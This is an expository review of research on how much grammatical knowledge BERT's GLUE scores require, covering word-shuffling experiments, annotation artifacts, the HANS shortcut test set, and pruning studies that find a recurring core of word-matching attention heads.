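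The shuffled model did much worse than the normal one when Sinha and colleagues tested its grammar before any fine-tuning. In one test, the models had to choose the right verb form even when another noun came between the subject and the verb. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can thus do poorly on agreement before fine-tuning and still do well on most of GLUE afterward. The shuffled model may learn some of the missing grammar during fine-tuning, though. When Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning data, scores fell on most tasks, most of all on CoLA, RTE and PAWS.

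Much of this difference did not show up in probing results. With one dependency-parsing probe, the normal model scored 80%, the shuffled one 69%, and the one that had seen only word frequencies 74%. That last model could not have learned syntax in pretraining, so the probe must have learned much of the parsing itself.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffled text kept some word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. Short sentences also keep some neighbouring words together by chance. From the shuffled model's vectors for two words, a simple classifier correctly predicted which came first 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for a model given no position information.

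Ravishankar and colleagues also tried harder tasks, mainly from SuperGLUE. On two of them the shuffled model lost less than 2 points on average, but on the others it lost about 8. Its accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, and guessing gives 50%. In WinoGrande, a model must work out who a pronoun refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", and its makers filtered out examples that a model could solve from word associations. The small losses on GLUE therefore reflect what its tasks require, and they don't show that word order is unimportant for understanding language in general.

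### Grammar comes early and task performance late

If better knowledge of grammar led to better task performance, the two should improve together as a model is pretrained on more text. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words.

Probes for syntax reached 90% of their total improvement after about 10 million words of pretraining. On BLiMP, models pretrained on 100 million words were within 9 points of human accuracy, and the remaining data added only 6 points. Models learned agreement earliest, mostly before 10 million words, while questions and other constructions that link distant words took up to 100 million.

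Performance on five SuperGLUE tasks, including RTE, mostly improved fastest after the pretraining text passed a billion words, and it was still rising at 30 billion. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, probably far more than it needed to learn grammar.

So growing grammatical knowledge can't explain the later gains. Zhang and colleagues think that common sense may explain many of them, because results on a probe for pronouns whose interpretation requires common sense also improved only after a billion words. They add that a model may encode grammar long before using it. In related work, RoBERTa learned to encode grammatical cues from far less text than it needed to prefer them over superficial ones. Grammatical knowledge could also be necessary for these tasks without being sufficient.

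The late gains may partly depend on the training procedure. Zhang and colleagues point out that T5 did about as well with 500 million distinct words as with 34 billion when it trained equally long on both.

### How much of the GLUE gain each explanation covers

For each task, the table shows each model's gain over no pretraining as a rough share of the gain from pretraining on normal English. The first column uses Chiang and Lee's pairs of numbers, and the second uses Sinha and colleagues' shuffled sentences. The two studies used models and datasets of very different sizes, so the difference between the columns isn't meaningful.

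| Task | Pairs of numbers | Shuffled English |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 90% | not tested |
| QNLI | 71% | 89% |
| MRPC | 66% | 84% |
| MNLI | 32% | 83% |
| QQP | 31% | about 97% |
| SST-2 | none | 72% |
| RTE | not tested | 75% |
| CoLA | not tested | 52% |

The simplest optimisation explanation, that any earlier training gives the weights a good starting point, accounts for almost none of the gain. Pretraining on random numbers did not help Chiang and Lee's models and slightly harmed Hu and colleagues'. The data need some structure, and it is then hard to tell whether pretraining provides a good starting point or a useful skill. The results from the frozen networks and the reused bracket heads support the skill explanation. The morphology scores and the failed runs show that the starting point and the path of training matter too.

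General skills, such as comparing distant tokens, could explain most of the gain on STS-B and much of it on QNLI and MRPC. Particular heads may well implement these skills, so the functions of BERT's components might explain those scores without being linguistic. But processing real language requires the same skills, and a model pretrained on English could use them to follow grammatical relations.

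For SST-2, QQP and MNLI, the more important contribution of pretraining seems to be knowledge of word meanings, as far as a model can infer them from surrounding words. This is knowledge of language, but not of grammar.

That leaves about 3% to 28% of the gain on the accuracy tasks for word order in pretraining. Grammar may account for even less, because the shuffled model also has to adjust to normal sentences during fine-tuning. But that model kept some local word order and could learn more from the task, so the remainder isn't a strict limit on what grammar contributes.

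CoLA may be the exception, because nearly half its gain disappeared when the pretraining text was shuffled, but the scores are too noisy to be sure. The normal model's CoLA score had a standard deviation of 21 points across fine-tuning runs. A model pretrained on text that kept pairs of neighbouring words together scored 50.8, almost as high as the normal model, but keeping groups of four together gave a score of only 35.3, even though this preserved more of the word order.

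## How much of GLUE can be solved without grammar?

Models pretrained only on sentences with shuffled words still did well on most of GLUE, perhaps because most of the tasks require little grammar. If a shortcut such as counting shared words is enough for a high score, that score isn't evidence that BERT uses its grammatical heads, even if those heads track verbs and objects accurately.

### Guessing the label from half of the input

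In MNLI, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. It should be impossible to find the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It was right on 53.9% of MNLI's matched test set, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, it was right 67.0% of the time.

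The clues come from how people made the data. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The SNLI guidelines gave an example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

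Many workers used general words like "animal" for entailment, added a purpose or a cause for neutral, and used words like "never" and "nothing" for contradiction.

BERT scores about 84% on MNLI, so these clues could account for up to two fifths of its lead over always giving the same answer. Gururangan and colleagues tested three earlier models, but not BERT. The best of these scored 87.6% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 64.1% on the others. Because 64.1% is well above chance, that model also used the premise. The gap between the two scores may overstate its reliance on the clues, because examples with obvious clues may be easier in other ways.

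### Shuffling the words

Removing word order is a more direct test of grammar. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that fine-tuned models had classified correctly, shuffled the words of one sentence, and checked whether the answer changed. They averaged the results over BERT, RoBERTa and the similar model ALBERT, and balanced the labels so that guessing would preserve 50% of the answers. In a second test, they swapped just two nouns, turning "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

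In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) shuffled every sentence in the development sets and averaged the scores of 32 BERT-base models per task. They also used GPT-2, a model that predicts the next token, to search for the most probable order of the shuffled words, then gave BERT the sentences in that order.

The first two columns of numbers show the share of correct answers that stayed correct in Pham and colleagues' tests. The last three show BERT's scores in Whitammer and colleagues' tests.

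| Task | One sentence shuffled | Two nouns swapped | Normal order | All sentences shuffled | Order guessed by GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 71.8% | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |
| RTE | 75.7% | 85.9% | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| QQP | 83.2% | 86.9% | 90.6 | 74.2 | 88.9 |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 96.5% | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 97.8% | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 94.3% | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
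| MNLI | not tested | not tested | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| STS-B | see below | see below | 88.3 | 82.1 | 87.8 |

(For QQP, the paper appears to have swapped the labels for accuracy and F1. The table uses the figures that fit BERT's usual accuracy.)

On STS-B, shuffling one sentence lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 89.7 to 87.8. The survival rates on the other tasks are less impressive than they look, because guessing alone would preserve half the answers. RTE's 75.7% is only about halfway between guessing and full survival. Shuffling both sentences is also much more damaging and lowers QQP accuracy to 74.2%, while always answering "not duplicate" would score 63%. BERT therefore uses word order on most of these tasks.

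Part of the damage may come from the strangeness of the input, since BERT wasn't trained on shuffled sentences. The last column reduces this problem by giving BERT the words in an order guessed by GPT-2. The words alone don't determine whether the original was "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" or "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse", so if labels often depended on such differences, BERT would do badly on the guessed orders. Outside CoLA, it loses at most 6 points, so word order adds little information that can't be inferred from the words. But GPT-2 needs a good command of grammar to make that inference, so the result doesn't show that a system without grammar would do as well.

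The results differ on CoLA. Shuffling usually makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable, and the models mostly change their answer accordingly, as a model that judges grammar should. Because the labels are balanced, about 50% of the answers stay the same.

Pham and colleagues estimate that a single word is enough to predict the label for at least 60% of SST-2. They took reviews that RoBERTa still labelled correctly after five different shuffles of the words, used a standard tool to find the word that mattered most to each prediction, and looked it up in a list of positive and negative words. All 174 reviews whose top word was on the positive list were positive, and 119 of the 126 with a negative top word were negative. These reviews make up only a third of the development set, so the 60% estimate assumes that words missing from the list are about as informative.

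For MNLI, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both sentences of each example 100 times so that no word stayed in place. For 98.7% of examples, RoBERTa-large chose the correct label on at least one shuffle, which is easy to achieve with 100 attempts and three labels. A more useful measure is its accuracy on shuffles of the examples it originally got right, which was 70.7%. A model that ignored word order would score 100%, and a BiLSTM scored 80.0%.

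A correct answer on shuffled words can still involve some grammar. For RoBERTa and similar models, answers stayed correct more often when words ended up near the parts of speech that usually surround them, so these models may partly reconstruct the sentence. People can do this too, with difficulty. Two experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because Sinha and colleagues had selected pairs that it got right.

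Two training experiments show more clearly how little sensitivity to word order affects scores on these tasks. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. This made it 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to shuffling, but its average scores changed by only -0.3 to +1.0 points. The largest gain, on RTE, amounts to about three examples. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to spread its predictions as evenly as possible across the labels for shuffled MNLI pairs. The share of examples with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal sentences went from 90.5% to 90.8%.

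### When shared words point to the wrong answer

Shuffled sentences are unnatural. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, instead wrote grammatical sentences on which shortcuts fail. Their test set, HANS, targets three shortcuts for deciding that a premise entails a hypothesis:

- Lexical overlap: all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. ("The doctor near the actor danced" contains "The actor danced".)
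- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "The artist slept".)

A model that relies on word overlap will predict that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", because every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. Getting this right requires distinguishing the subject from the object. The same shortcut gives the right answer for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". The HANS dataset tests for shortcuts like this with 30,000 examples from 30 templates. Half of the examples are entailments, and a model that always follows the shortcuts gets only those right.

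BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, came close to that, getting nearly all the entailments right and most of the non-entailments wrong. It rejected none of the pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. It did better on some other types, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", where it was right 39% of the time. Linguists who took the test scored 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76% but did about equally well on entailments and non-entailments, so they don't seem to have relied on the same shortcuts.

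Pretrained BERT's success at subject-verb agreement shows that it already had the knowledge to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. They mostly blame the MNLI training data, where 2,158 examples fit the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

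The MNLI score also depends very little on getting such cases right. The 261 examples are 0.07% of the training set. If the development set has a similar share, a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a point. But BERT's failures on HANS don't tell us how much of its 84% on MNLI comes from overlap, because pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of the training set.

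### Equal scores from different strategies

The 0% on swapped subjects and objects came from a single model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. On some other types of example, the models did consistently poorly. None scored above 4% on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

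All these models began with the same pretrained heads and MLPs and reached almost the same MNLI score, yet they differed widely in how well they distinguished subjects from objects. The score alone therefore can't show which grammatical functions a model uses.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the 100 models fall into two groups. They took two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, mixed the weights in varying proportions, and measured the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of each mixture on ordinary MNLI examples. The barrier between the models is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two models' losses:

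$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\sup_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\big(\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

A high barrier means a ridge separates the two models in the loss landscape. Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. They grouped 100 QQP models and 48 CoLA models the same way, and compared the groups on ordinary and special test sets. One special set, PAWS-QQP, is a version of PAWS made from QQP questions. The second CoLA set takes its sentences from linguistics publications that the training data didn't use.

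| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS, overlap without entailment (accuracy) | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP (F1) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| PAWS-QQP (F1) | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA, same sources (Matthews correlation) | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| CoLA, other sources (Matthews correlation) | 53.7 | 57.6 |

The evidence for distinct strategies is strongest on MNLI. The 12 models in the smaller group treat sentences much like unordered sets of words. The larger group does better on lexical overlap but is more prone to the constituent shortcut, which requires recognising a complete clause. A model may therefore use grammatical knowledge to apply a wrong rule. The functions of its grammatical heads would then help explain its score without showing that it reasons correctly about entailment.

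The groups don't explain all the variation, since HANS scores within the larger group have a standard deviation of 11 points. On QQP, the groups barely differ on the special test, and on CoLA, the smaller group has only one model.

Different strategies could also be one reason pruning keeps different heads in different runs. If 12% of MNLI runs end up in the smaller group, five runs have about an even chance of including at least one from that group. Pruning models from both groups would show whether the strategy affects which heads pruning keeps.

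### Which failures are easy to repair

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, and BERT then did very well on HANS. Its MNLI score hardly changed (84.4% compared with 84.1%). But BERT had partly learned the templates. When the researchers left out entailments with a passive premise but kept the passive examples that aren't entailments, BERT got 0% on the type they had left out.

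Adding far fewer examples also has some effect. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) added up to 1,215 examples with subject and object inverted, about 0.3% of the MNLI training set. On another construction, with the premise "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and the hypothesis "The managers heard the secretary", accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. When the subject had a relative clause, it rose only from 7% to 13%. Accuracy on some true entailments fell from 99% to 71%, so part of the gain came from answering "entailment" less often.

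Further training can reduce BERT's reliance on shortcuts without new examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) continued training BERT on the MNLI examples that a bag-of-words model had trouble learning. This raised overall HANS accuracy by 8.4 points to 70.5%, while training on the same number of random examples made almost no difference. MNLI therefore contains some evidence against the shortcuts, but ordinary fine-tuning makes little use of it.

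Longer fine-tuning helps only some runs. On QQP, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary between the groups drifted towards the larger, better one, while those in the middle of the smaller group became more firmly part of it. More pretraining seems to help more. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer than BERT, did much better on lexical overlap and showed no clear groups. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that larger models and more pretraining data both improve results on tests like HANS, because the models generalise better from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut.

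BERT's low HANS scores therefore still hold for BERT, but they don't indicate what newer models can do. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base gave 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on its examples of lexical overlap without entailment. A method that finds shortcuts in the training data and trains BERT to discount them raised the second figure to 54.3%, though this varied widely between runs, and lowered BERT's MNLI score by about one point.

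Word overlap may still matter for much larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, on inferences that involve metaphors. The model tended to do better on datasets where premise and hypothesis had similar wording. But those datasets also tended to have shorter sentences, so they may just be easier.

### What a high score implies on each task

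The table gives a judgement of how much grammar a model needs to score about as well as BERT. It excludes knowledge of word meanings, which most of the tasks require. A perfect score would require more grammar, since the hardest examples may be the ones that depend on sentence structure.

| Task | Grammar implied | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Much | Shuffling reduces the score to zero. The score drops by about 6 points on sentences from other sources, so some of the skill is specific to the training material. |
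| RTE | Some | It is the most sensitive to shuffling after CoLA. But BERT beats a constant answer by only about 12 points, so there is little performance to explain. |
| MNLI | Little to some | Shuffling costs 18 points, but models with the same score differ widely in whether they tell subjects from objects. |
| QQP | Little to some | Shuffling both questions costs 16 points, but BERT does badly when rearranged words change the meaning. |
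| MRPC | Little | A constant answer scores 68%, and swapping two nouns hardly ever changes the prediction. |
| QNLI | Little | Most answers survive a shuffled question, partly because some heads match similar words in the question and the answer. |
| SST-2 | Little | The sentiment of one word often settles the label. |
| STS-B | Very little | BERT keeps 93% of its correlation with human ratings when both sentences are shuffled. |
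| WNLI | None | BERT does worse than guessing. |

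## What do the heads found in every good subnetwork compute?

If most GLUE tasks require little grammar, the heads that BERT relies on may do something simpler. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, pruned it many times, and found nine attention heads in every resulting subnetwork. Four of them match words that occur in both sentences. This is the most direct link so far between what particular heads do and a GLUE score. But the overlap shortcut, which HANS tests for with misleading sentence pairs, also relies on matching words.

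### Learning a mask

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base once on MNLI and once on QQP, froze the weights, and searched for masks by gradient descent. During the search, the mask variable $\xi_h$ of a head can take any value between 0 and 1, and the head contributes

$$\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)+(1-\xi_h)\,\overline{\mathrm{Att}}_h$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Att}}_h$ is its average output over the training data. MLPs work the same way. A head with $\xi_h=0$ adds the same vector whatever the sentence, which is called mean ablation. Replacing the output with zeros, as Prasanna and colleagues did, also removes any constant part that later layers have adapted to, so the damage can exceed what the head's information about the sentence was worth.

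Bhaskar and colleagues cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) for this choice. That paper compares other kinds of intervention, but it includes an example of how an unnatural one can mislead. One head in GPT-2 small detects repeated names and helps the model complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the repeated name, the head appeared to hurt the model's performance, probably because the noise disrupted the head itself.

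The search minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_1(\rho-\rho^*)+\lambda_2(\rho-\rho^*)^2$$

The first term measures how far the subnetwork's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. $\rho$ is the share of components that the mask currently removes (its sparsity), and $\rho^*$ is the target. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower this sum while gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it, so missing the target adds more and more to the sum.

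Each mask variable is partly random during the search:

$$s=\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\Big),\qquad \xi=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ maps its input to the same range, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is the learned parameter. The paper's formula lacks the first logarithm, apparently by mistake. A larger $\alpha$ makes the component more likely to stay on. Stretching $s$ slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clipping it to between 0 and 1 makes exact zeros and ones common. At the end, a threshold turns every variable into 0 or 1.

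Xia, Zhong and Chen introduced the method in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (2022). They wanted a small, fast BERT, so they trained the weights along with the masks. Their smallest model reached 80.6% on MNLI with 4.4 million of the 85 million weights in BERT's layers. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the weights fixed because they wanted to explain the model they started with.

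Prasanna and colleagues scored each component's importance separately. Learning a mask adjusts all components together, so it is less likely to discard both heads when two do the same job. Unlike Prasanna and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a single fine-tuned model, using 12 seeds at each sparsity. Any differences between their masks must therefore come from the search. Even if the masks agree, a model from another fine-tuning run might depend on different heads.

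### Similar MNLI scores with very different HANS scores

The search never removed an MLP, though it could have. One likely reason is that an MLP and a head each count as one component towards the sparsity target, but an MLP is much larger and removing it probably does more damage. Because every MLP remains, the subnetworks keep about three quarters of the weights in BERT's layers even at 70% sparsity.

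Bhaskar and colleagues focused on four kinds of HANS example that their model handled relatively well. In all of them, the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis:

- Swap: the subject and object trade places.
- Preposition: the premise has a phrase after its subject, as in "The tourist by the manager saw the artists".
- "If" clause: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" comes with "The actor ran".
- Verb clause: "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" comes with "The tourists shouted".

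The full model got 86.7% of the swaps right. The best of the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned got 66%, so the full model is unusually good at telling subjects from objects.

At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3% of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on "if" clauses ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. They also differed in which cases they handled better. One got 50.2% on "if" clauses and 19.5% on swaps, while another got 18.0% and 41.4%. The full model scored 33.0% on "if" clauses, so pruning sometimes improved accuracy there, presumably by removing heads that made the model more likely to use the shortcut.

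At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still scored 74-76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on all four kinds of HANS example. Always giving the same answer on MNLI scores 35%, so these subnetworks keep more than four fifths of BERT's improvement over that baseline. Most of the MNLI score therefore doesn't depend on the abilities that these HANS examples test.

In the earlier pruning experiments, Prasanna and colleagues' good subnetworks also averaged 76% on MNLI. They too may have lost the heads that keep BERT from relying on shortcuts, and only the surviving heads were examined for linguistic functions.

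The results leave open whether a small subnetwork can generalise. Bhaskar and colleagues fitted the masks to MNLI, where few examples contradict the shortcuts, so keeping heads that matter only on HANS would have done little to improve the fit. A search that also matched the full model's predictions on HANS might find a sparse subnetwork that does well on both datasets.

The pattern on QQP was similar but weaker, with subnetworks at 30% and 60% sparsity. The difficult test used the 8,696 question pairs in PAWS-QQP that share their words but differ in meaning. The full model got only 14.8% of these right, so pruning could not lower accuracy much further.

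### Nine heads in every subnetwork

The nine heads appear in all 24 MNLI subnetworks, 12 at each sparsity. If each of the sparser 12 had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads common to all of them would be

$$144\times 0.3^{12}\approx 0.00008$$

So chance does not explain this result, although random masks are easy to beat when every mask comes from the same model. The comparison with QQP is more informative because the QQP model was fine-tuned separately. Eight heads appear in all the QQP subnetworks, and five of them are also among the nine for MNLI. Two random sets of these sizes would share half a head on average. In Prasanna and colleagues' study, the overlap between the MNLI and QQP super-survivors was less than twice what chance predicts.

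This suggests that the low agreement between earlier masks came partly from the importance scores. Learned masks consistently keep a small set of heads, and the heads that survive often at 50% sparsity also tend to survive at 70% (a rank correlation of 0.82). Outside that set, masks learned for the same fine-tuned model still varied with the random seed, enough to change which HANS examples a subnetwork could solve.

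We can't check whether the nine heads were among the earlier super-survivors, because Bhaskar and colleagues used the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, while Prasanna and colleagues used the lowercase version. The two versions were pretrained separately, so heads with the same number don't correspond.

### What the nine heads attend to

Bhaskar and colleagues looked at example attention maps and measured how much of each head's attention fitted the patterns they saw. Four of the nine heads attend between words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Given "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", these heads link "doctor" to "doctor" even though the word has changed from subject to object. Other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or the next token. Other heads in the higher layers are harder to describe, but often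 attend to the separator.

The heads that recur on QQP behave similarly, as did the pair that Kovaleva and colleagues had found on STS-B and RTE.

Five heads recur across two separately fine-tuned models, so pretraining may have produced them. Bhaskar and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it. It is plausible because GPT-2 small has heads that detect repeated names without any fine-tuning on sentence pairs. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports that heads of this type respond to any repeated token, not only names.

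The functions of BERT's heads can therefore help explain a GLUE score, but the functions common to all the subnetworks are shallow. Finding the same word in two sentences requires no knowledge of subjects, objects or clauses. A head that does this would still look linguistic in the earlier test based on attention patterns, because its attention map changes with the input and so would probably count as heterogeneous.

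### Removing the heads

If the nine heads only supported shortcuts, removing them should improve BERT's performance on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each one from the full MNLI model by mean ablation. The table gives the accuracy after each removal, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Removed | MNLI | Swap | Preposition | "If" clause | Verb clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
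| One other head (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 3, head 11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
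| Layer 9, head 9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing head 0 of layer 4 lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points on MNLI but by 41.3 points on swaps. Removing three of the early heads lowers MNLI accuracy by 2.9 points and accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%. On QQP, removing the same layer 4 head lowers accuracy by 1.0 point on ordinary questions and from 14.8% to 3.3% on the difficult PAWS-QQP pairs.

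Bhaskar and colleagues infer that heads outside the core build on what the core heads compute. To reject a subject-object swap, a model has to detect that "doctor" is the subject in one sentence and the object in the other. A natural way to do this would be to first find the matching word and then compare its roles. A subnetwork with only the matching step finds a partner for every word and predicts "entailment". A model without the matching step can't compare the roles, even if the heads that track subjects and objects are intact.

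They also describe the losses as superadditive, meaning that removing the heads together causes a larger loss than the sum of the separate losses. This is true for swaps (83.1 points against 75.8) and narrowly for prepositions (62.4 against 59.9), but for the two kinds of clause the joint loss is smaller than the sum. On MNLI itself, the separate effects nearly cancel out, yet removing all three heads lowers the score by 2.9 points, so these heads may partly substitute for one another on ordinary sentences.

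The dependence on early heads is convincing, but the table leaves some doubt about what they do. All four columns of HANS results contain only non-entailments, so removing a head could lower accuracy just by making BERT answer "entailment" more often when two sentences share their words. Results on matching true entailments would help rule this out. With the three heads removed, BERT answers "entailment" on 96% of swaps, so this shortcut of relying on shared words evidently doesn't need them, and on these examples they matter more for overcoming it than for following it.

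Heads in the later layers are better described as "heuristic". Removing head 10 of layer 10 lowers MNLI accuracy by 1.8 points but raises accuracy on "if" clauses by 8.1. Removing head 11 of layer 8 has a similar effect, so the nine heads don't all play the same role.

Switching off the core wouldn't make BERT more reliable, because the core finds matching words, a useful step in comparing two sentences. Switching off heads can help when they do little besides supporting a shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in film reviews by inserting one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these reviews and found a few late heads that read the names and pushed the prediction towards the associated label. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, but by only 6 with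 those heads switched off. Accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than a point, since spotting an actor's name doesn't help in judging a review.

### Competing subnetworks or a growing one

BERT's accuracy on MNLI levels off early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy on HANS starts to rise much later. This resembles grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeeds. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) explains one case of grokking as a competition between two largely separate subnetworks.

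Merrill and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to output the product of three of its 40 inputs, each 1 or -1. The network had to learn which three from the training examples. They removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as every prediction stayed the same, and counted the rest. When the network began to generalise, this number fell by orders of magnitude, to six or eight. The weights of a few neurons had grown rapidly, and these neurons now determined the predictions instead of the many that had fitted the training examples.

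If BERT works the same way, the subnetworks that generalise should have little in common with those that don't, and fewer components should matter once generalisation begins. Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against both predictions. The nine heads appear in both kinds of subnetwork and also in subnetworks from the last checkpoint before HANS accuracy began to rise.

They tested the other prediction by measuring effective size, which is the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given dataset is within 3% of the full model's. They pruned each checkpoint to sparsities 5 points apart and averaged the results over three seeds. During fine-tuning, effective size stayed roughly flat on MNLI but rose sharply on HANS as the model began to generalise. By the end, every subnetwork missing more than 30% of the model's components generalised worse than the full model.

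Part of this rise follows from the definition. Before BERT generalises, it gets nearly all of these HANS examples wrong, and a small subnetwork can easily match that low accuracy. Merrill and colleagues' measure is stricter because it requires identical predictions, not just similar accuracy. The large effective size at the end is better evidence, though the search fitted its masks to MNLI.

Competing strategies can also share components. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. The model first copied the label of a matching example in its input. Later it relied on labels memorised in training, though it still needed to see the right label somewhere in the input. The later strategy replaced the earlier one but used nearly the same second-layer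 heads, while the first-layer heads changed function. A common core in BERT is thus evidence against separate subnetworks, but not against competition between strategies that share heads.

### How far the result extends

The main experiments cover one fine-tuned BERT for each of two tasks. Both tasks compare two sentences, which makes word matching useful, so the core might look quite different on CoLA or SST-2. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment on two other models of similar size. In RoBERTa, 11 heads recurred across subnetworks, and removing them had a similar but smaller effect. Removing the most important head lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 89.8% on swaps and from 93.2% to 73.9% on prepositions.

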